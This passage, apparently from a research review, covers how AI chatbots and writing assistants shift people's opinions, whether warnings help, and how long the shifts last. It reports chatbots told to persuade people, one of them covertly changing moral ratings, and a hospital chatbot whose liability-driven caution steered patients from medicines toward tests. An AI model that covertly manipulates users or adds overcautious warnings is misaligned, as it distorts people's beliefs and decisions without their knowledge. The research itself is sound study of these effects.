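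The warnings may not have prevented people from applying the bias to new cases. In the second experiment, people who were warned put 59% of the ambiguous half-dark samples in the category the AI had wrongly favoured, while people who were not warned put 66% there. This difference could be due to chance, and warned and unwarned people did not reliably differ in the first experiment either.

### Warnings about political chatbots

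Simple warnings have also reduced chatbots' influence on political opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand report two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot instructed to change their minds about housing policy or one of 15 other issues, such as the minimum wage. Some first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

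The warning reduced the shift in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), based on averaging the percentage reductions across topics and types of warning. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning shifted by about 8 points on average, and the warning reduced this by about 2 points, which would be only a quarter. The warning helped by both measures, but the size of the benefit depends on how the results are averaged.

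In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, although both estimates were imprecise.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a specific warning made ChatGPT less persuasive, but a general one did not. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a US citizen. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

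People were first randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first read nothing, and the second read that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The third read that ChatGPT's training data might favour the political side they opposed. The fourth also saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party, and read about his donations to that side.

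| Warning | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Bias against the person's party | 0.93 |
| The same, with information about Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest warning made the chatbot 28% less persuasive (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). It also reduced the share of people who gave up their misconception completely from 34% to 22%. The general notice weakened persuasion by only 0.03 points (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.20), so its effect must have been smaller than the strongest warning's.

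In their conversations with the chatbot, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but they weren't noticeably more dismissive. They seem to have resisted the chatbot by thinking up counterarguments rather than by ignoring what it said.

### The cost of distrust

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, this resistance made people less accurate, at least judged by what most economists believe. The warning contained no information about whether the chatbot's economics was right. Democrats read that ChatGPT might lean right and Republicans read that it might lean left, although all of them used the same model with the same instructions. A politician who wanted people to ignore an accurate chatbot could use the same kind of warning.

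The strongest warning also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = 0.20) and slightly reduced their trust in AI chatbots generally (d = 0.10). Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't significantly reduce trust in AI, but that doesn't show that people would still have accepted an accurate correction, because the chatbots in their study always tried to persuade people on issues with reasonable arguments on both sides.

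The tissue experiments also couldn't show whether warnings hurt accuracy by making people reject correct advice. Warnings did not noticeably increase errors on samples that the AI classified correctly, but people could classify nearly all of those samples without help, so ignoring the AI would have caused few errors. If a task is too hard for people to do alone, a warning that makes them reject the AI's errors may also make them reject its correct answers.

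### Why the results differ

A warning may have helped in the tissue experiments and not in the co-writing experiment because people could check the answer only in the former. Someone who distrusts the AI's label can look at the tissue sample again and see which colour is more common, but no such check can settle whether the death penalty should be legal. This can't be the whole explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced shifts on questions of opinion, including the death penalty.

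The content of the warning may matter more. The general notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no detectable effect, and the failure of the co-writing warning fits the same pattern if that warning resembled an ordinary disclaimer. But Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as their specific one. The general warning told people that an AI could have motives and might try to manipulate them, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice mentioned developers' efforts to prevent bias, which may have been reassuring. A warning may need to give people a reason to suspect that the AI is working against them, whether or not it names a side. However, no experiment has directly compared the two general messages, and the tissue experiments found some benefit from a warning that mentioned errors and bias but no intent to manipulate.

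DiGiuseppe and Robison's results also can't show whether their party warnings worked because they were specific or because they linked ChatGPT to a disliked group. To separate these explanations, they would have needed to tell other participants that ChatGPT leaned towards their own party.

Co-writing could also be harder to resist than conversation. A person who distrusts a chatbot can argue with it, as people did after the strongest party warning. A writing assistant's ideas become part of the person's own text, and people who infer their attitudes from what they have written may not discount that text just because they distrust the assistant. This would also explain why telling people about the bias afterwards didn't help, since they had already written the essay. But the co-writing and chatbot experiments differed in topics, warnings and models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect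 of writing. The shopping experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because clear labels had little effect even though the recommendations came from a separate source.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because small experiments can miss a modest benefit. If the second co-writing experiment divided its 1,097 people evenly between no AI, AI without a warning, AI with a warning beforehand and AI with a debriefing afterwards, each group had about 274. If the assistant shifted attitudes by 0.4 standard deviations and people's earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 0.14 standard deviations, or just over a third of the shift. It would probably have detected a warning that halved the shift, but it could easily have missed a 28% reduction like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found. However, Williams-Ceci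 told Dolan that neither the warning nor the debriefing "made any dent" in the shift, which suggests that the estimated benefits were close to zero.

The shopping result is similarly uncertain. Labels and a briefing lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The true reduction could be as large as 12 or 13 points, more than a third of the 34 points that active promotion had added.

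Researchers could test these explanations by giving two warnings, one about mistakes and one about manipulation, to people who write with a biased assistant and people who discuss the same issue with a biased chatbot. If only the manipulation warning worked, and it worked in both settings, its content would be the likely explanation. If both warnings worked with the chatbot and neither worked with the assistant, the act of writing would be a better explanation.

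### Other ways to protect people

People might protect themselves by forming their own view before they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. People judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, which they saw either before or after giving their own judgment. Incorrect support affected their judgments, particularly when it came first.

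But giving an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't stop people from learning a bias over time, as the moving-dots experiment showed. Practising alone first also didn't protect people in Vicente and Matute's 2023 tissue experiments.

Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the original idea is his. The co-writing experiments did not test this habit. People in the second 2026 experiment had reported their opinions weeks before, and their views still shifted, but answering a survey question takes much less thought than writing out the reasons for an opinion.

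Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside the biased suggestions. The labels in the shopping experiment appeared next to the sponsored books but had little effect on what people chose. A label on a one-sided argument might work differently.

Changing what the assistant offers may help more than adding a warning. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people's answers resembled the AI's suggestion most when the suggestion was a complete answer rather than an outline. The researchers also built an indicator showing writers how similar their text was to the AI's. People who tried it while thinking aloud used it to decide when to paraphrase and how much they wanted the AI to shape their text. The study did not measure whether the indicator protected their opinions, and a writer can lower the similarity by rewording a suggestion while keeping its idea.

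## How long the shifts last

The main experiments on co-writing, faces and partisan chatbots measured people's answers while they worked with the AI or shortly afterwards. Vicente and Matute tested people after taking the AI away, but in the same session. In the second co-writing experiment of 2026, the researchers surveyed people weeks before the writing task but do not seem to have surveyed them again weeks after it. So it is unknown whether these shifts last until the next day.

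The closest evidence comes mostly from studies of chatbots that researchers told to persuade people. A field experiment in a Chinese hospital is a partial exception, because its chatbot leaned in one direction without being told to persuade.

### What a follow-up has to measure

Retention is the share of the immediate shift that remains at a later measurement:

Retention = (AI group − control group, at follow-up) / (AI group − control group, immediately)

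Suppose 60% of people who have just talked with a biased chatbot support closing a high street to cars, compared with 50% of a control group. Over the next month a local newspaper campaigns for closure, and the figures become 57% and 53%. The difference has fallen from 10 points to 4, so retention is 40%. If the researchers had not surveyed the control group again, they might have compared 57% with the original 50% and concluded that 70% of the shift remained.

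Dropout can also distort the result. If people who disliked the chatbot's arguments ignore the second survey, those who answer it will look more persuaded than the original group was. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same people to calculate the differences in both surveys and checking that similar numbers dropped out of each group. Participants should have no further contact with the AI between the surveys, because a second conversation could renew a shift that had already faded.

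Even a well-run follow-up gives an imprecise answer when the immediate shift is small, because retention divides one uncertain number by another.

### One month after a persuasive conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with chatbots told to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations averaged nine minutes. A month later, the researchers again surveyed people who had talked with GPT-4o and compared their opinions with those of a control group that had had no persuasive conversation. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. The immediate effect in the first set was roughly 9 or 10 points on a 100-point scale, so between 3 and 4 points would have remained.

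Chatbots' effect on voters' support for a candidate faded at a similar rate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on an experiment by Lin and colleagues, reports that chatbots arguing for one candidate raised support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of this increase, less than one point, remained a month later. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the experiment involved over 2,300 Americans in late summer 2024, when they were also hearing a lot about both candidates from other sources.

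### Up to ten months later

The longest follow-up is in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had people discuss one of ten British policy proposals with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers, many of whom had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

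In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 people (about 70% of the original participants) rated the same proposals again. The table shows the effects in points on a 100-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals for the follow-up.

| Persuader | Immediately | 5 to 10 months later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

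Only the AI's effect was still detectable, possibly because it was larger to begin with. This result doesn't show that shifts in opinion fade more slowly after talking with an AI. If the humans' effect had also fallen to 14% of its original size, about 1.0 point would have remained, well within the confidence interval.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, which is a weakness. Dropout is a smaller concern, because people who had talked with the AI returned at about the same rate as those who had talked with humans. The AI's advantage over humans also held up in checks that allowed for different kinds of people dropping out.

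A demand effect is unlikely to explain a difference that lasts for months. As Hackenburg and colleagues argue, people who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have little reason to keep doing so.

The effect in their donation experiment was less lasting. People could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had just talked with the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group. About four and a half months later they received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Average donations in the AI and canvasser groups differed by 1.4 pence (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0).

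### Does a small part of the shift stay?

If a shift lost the same proportion every month, and 40% remained after one month, the share remaining after ten months would be

0.40¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

At that rate, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.001 points. Some people in the follow-up had talked with the AI only five months earlier, but even for them, only 1% of the effect, or 0.13 points, would remain. Both numbers are below the confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, so steady exponential decay does not fit.

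A model in which part of the shift never fades fits better. For example, 14% of the shift might be permanent while the other 86% shrinks to 30% of its size each month. About 40% of the shift would then remain after one month (14% + 0.30 × 86%), and 14% would remain after ten months.

However, the data don't show that any part of the shift is permanent. It could also keep fading, but more and more slowly. For example, if the fraction remaining after t months were 1 / (1 + t)^1.32, 40% would remain after one month and 4% after ten. Four per cent of the initial 12.9 points is about 0.5 points, just inside the confidence interval.

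Both calculations also combine two studies with different issues and participants. The one-month figures come from GPT-4o, which used a range of persuasion strategies. The later study used newer models that all relied on giving people as much information as possible, and its conversations typically lasted 14 minutes instead of nine. If more than 40% of the newer conversations' effect had remained after a month, it could have faded more steadily than this comparison suggests. Researchers would have to survey the same people several times to learn how the effect fades.

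An average also doesn't show how the remaining effect is spread across people. If 14% of the average shift remains, everyone may have kept about a seventh of their shift, or about one person in seven may have kept all of it while the rest went back to their old opinion.

### A moral shift that seemed to grow

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift that was larger after two weeks than at first. The 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight events were from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly.

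After rating each event, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the events, the chatbot secretly tried to change their rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a neutral chatbot discussed topics such as whether dogs or cats are better. Participants then rated the event again, and 47 of them rated all eight events once more 14 to 16 days later.

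This chatbot was told to persuade, but people did not seem to notice. They found it about as likeable and convincing as the neutral chatbot, so the experiment is one of the closest to a test of how long hidden influence lasts.

The researchers measured change as a proportion of each person's initial rating. For the persuasive chatbot, a positive number means a shift in the direction it argued for.

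| | Immediately | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot | 0.087 | 0.158 |
| Neutral chatbot | −0.020 | 0.030 |
| Difference | 0.107 | 0.128 |

The first row nearly doubles, but the second also rises, so the difference between them grows by only about a fifth. Retention on this measure is 0.128 / 0.107, or about 120%.

This is too imprecise to show growth. The difference after two weeks was barely significant (p = 0.043), and its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from just above zero to 0.25. The researchers had also removed two outliers from an already small sample, and with a p-value so close to 0.05, including or excluding one or two people could change whether the result is significant. In their analysis of the ratings themselves, they found no significant change in either direction between the immediate and later ratings.

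A bigger problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be followed by less extreme ones. The persuasive chatbot always argued against the person's initial side of the scale, so a rating that drifted towards the middle by itself would look like persuasion. If someone rates an event 8 and two weeks later, by chance, rates it 7, the measure counts the drop as +0.125 for the persuasive chatbot but as −0.125 for the neutral one, where only increases are positive. Drift from both ends of the scale therefore adds up in the first row of the table but can cancel out in the second.

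Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral chatbot's events according to people's initial ratings. Ratings of events that started above 5 fell significantly between the immediate rating and the follow-up, even though nobody had argued for leniency. Ratings of events that the persuasive chatbot had discussed stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two groups of events shrank. Measured against the neutral chatbot's events, which is a fairer comparison, part of the shift towards leniency faded within two weeks.

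People also rated how severely the person in each event should be punished. The persuasive chatbot shifted these ratings at first, but two weeks later they no longer differed reliably from those with the neutral chatbot.

A larger experiment found a different kind of shift that did not noticeably fade. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested, with 400 participants, whether conversations with an AI could make people readier to accept that their beliefs might be wrong. The effect compared with a control group was 0.187 points, both immediately and 14 days later. The confidence interval for the change between the two measurements was about ±0.09 points, so the effect could have shrunk or grown by up to half.

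### Conspiracy beliefs and fact-checking skills

In an earlier study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk to GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed in. The conversations reduced their belief, and the reduction had hardly faded two months later. The effects of the political conversations had faded much more after one month. One possible reason for the difference is that the chatbot gave people specific evidence against a specific claim, which they could remember whenever the claim came up again. Opinions on taxes or immigration depend on many considerations, and people keep hearing new ones.

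Later research suggests that people may keep a corrected belief without getting better at judging new claims. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged misinformation more accurately with an AI's help. But over four weeks they became less accurate at judging new items without it, and the decline was steepest right after they had used the AI. The researchers suspect that people had come to depend on the AI or were tired.

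*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) followed 2,142 people in the United States, India and Singapore for a week after they had checked facts with different kinds of help. Chatbot users' ability to tell true from false fell compared with the control group's, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.09). People who had received links or a fixed text showed no sign of a drop.

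People also apply a learned bias to new cases, such as tissue samples they have never seen before. The bias may therefore last for a longer or shorter time than a change in one belief, and the conspiracy study can't show which.

### Patients who consulted a cautious chatbot

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied a chatbot that had no instruction to change anyone's mind. In June 2025, a large public hospital in Sichuan sent a chatbot link to a randomly chosen half of the patients who had booked appointments with certain doctors. These patients could use the chatbot before their visit to describe their symptoms and get general medical information.

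The chatbot's advice favored diagnostic tests over medicines. It attached a warning to about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medication and about 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without a warning 94.5% of the time. When the researchers sent the same first messages to six widely used models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, all six recommended tests far more freely than medicines. The researchers attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, since a harmful medicine is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than an unnecessary test.

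Treatment shifted in the same direction. Patients who received the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription and 2.7 points more likely to have a test. The averages over all visits were 87% for prescriptions and 23% for tests.

The link stopped working after the visit, so patients could not go back to this chatbot. Three to six months later, Chen and colleagues looked at the same patients' new hospital visits. The difference in prescriptions had disappeared. Visits by patients who had received the link were still 1.6 points more likely to include a test, about 59% of the original 2.7-point difference.

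That percentage is only a rough guide. The 1.6-point effect was marginally significant, and with two outcomes tested, one could easily reach that level by chance. The estimate includes only patients who returned to the hospital, although both groups returned at similar rates. The effect also seems large given that patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had a link. If a similar share of the returning patients had used it, and only they had changed, their later visits would have had to include tests about 9 percentage points more often (1.6 / 0.17).

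If the effect is real, patients may have learned from the chatbot to ask for tests. They may also have started to consult other AI tools with the same bias, in which case the follow-up would partly measure the effect of new exposure. Or the first tests may have found problems that doctors needed to check again, so testing would have continued even if nobody's preferences had changed.

As soon as the experiment ended, the doctors whose patients had received links went back to treating patients the way their colleagues did. These doctors had been exposed to the chatbot's bias only indirectly, through the few patients who had used it.

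This experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot's lean can affect real decisions, and suggests that some of the effect may last for months. But the control group had no chatbot, so part of the effect may have come from participants arriving better prepared rather than from the lean.

### Would a hidden bias last as long?

Shifts caused by a hidden bias may last longer than those caused by open persuasion. People who know that someone tried to persuade them can look for counterarguments later or discount what they heard. Someone who has written an essay with a biased assistant may remember the assistant's arguments as their own and have no reason to reconsider them. Many co-writers also put the assistant's ideas into their own words or added examples from their lives, which could involve a good deal of thought. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that attitudes tend to last longer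 when people have thought more carefully about the arguments.

The effects of slanted answers about obscure topics might also last. Someone who first learns about covenant marriage from a conservative chatbot has no earlier opinion to return to and may not hear about the subject again for years.

On the other hand, the persuasive chatbots gave people far more to remember than a writing assistant does. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. A writing assistant offers a few sentences, which people may accept because they sound reasonable and then forget. If its influence comes from making some arguments easier to think of during the survey, it could fade as soon as people think about other things. Teng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that conformity to other people's opinions lasts no more than three days.

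Learned bias in judgments of fact could also fade because people sometimes find out they were wrong. A doctor who has learned to repeat an AI's mistake may see the patient again, or receive a laboratory result that contradicts the diagnosis. But the bias could persist in areas such as hiring, where this feedback is rare because managers never find out how the candidates they rejected would have performed.

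The existing evidence can't settle how long the shifts last, and small shifts are hard to track over time. The 2023 writing assistants shifted attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations. If 40% of that shift remained after a month, it would be 0.08 standard deviations. Based on the figures Jordan and colleagues cite, detecting that would take around 6,000 people, or around 2,200 if attitudes were also measured before the writing task (assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two measurements). If 14% remained, it would take roughly 50,000 or 18,000. A follow-up of the original 1,506 participants could therefore have found no effect even if a good part of the shift had lasted.

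### What daily use could change

All these follow-ups measure how much of a shift remains after one or a few conversations, but many people use AI more often than that. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults in recent surveys said they use AI daily.

Daily exposure could turn a small, short-lived shift into a larger, stable one. Suppose each day's use shifts an opinion by s points and a share r of the accumulated shift remains the next day. After many days the total levels off at

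Total shift = s / (1 − r)

If 40% of a shift remains after 30 days and it fades by the same proportion each day, the fraction kept from one day to the next, r, is 0.40^(1/30), or about 0.97. Repeated daily shifts would then level off at a total of about 33 times one day's shift. A daily shift of 0.1 points, too small for most experiments to detect, would add up to about 3.3 points. If part of each day's shift never faded, the total would keep growing. For example, if 14% of each 0.1-point shift were permanent, that part alone would add 0.014 points a day, or about 5 points over a year.

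This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that the hundredth conversation is as persuasive as the first. People would hear the same arguments again, and those who already agreed could shift less. People would also encounter friends, newspapers and perhaps other AI systems with different views. Few people ask about the same political issue every day, although a general lean, such as a preference for caution, could appear in answers on many subjects.

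Repeated use could also change how much people trust the AI. In *Tailored to you*, people found a chatbot more competent and felt closer to it with each session, whichever version they used. They also told it more about themselves. Greater trust could make each new answer more influential, but more experience could help people notice a bias. In the experiments with faces and moving dots, the bias people learned grew from block to block, but those experiments lasted only one session.

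Researchers have begun to run experiments long enough to test whether the shifts last. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data from 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations with AI in four waves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to one of three chatbots or to no AI. Of those given a chatbot, 84% completed all 12 conversations over three weeks. The experiment was about sycophancy and personal advice, but the same design could test a political slant. Researchers would give one group a slanted chatbot and another a neutral one, take both away after three weeks, and survey everyone again a month later.
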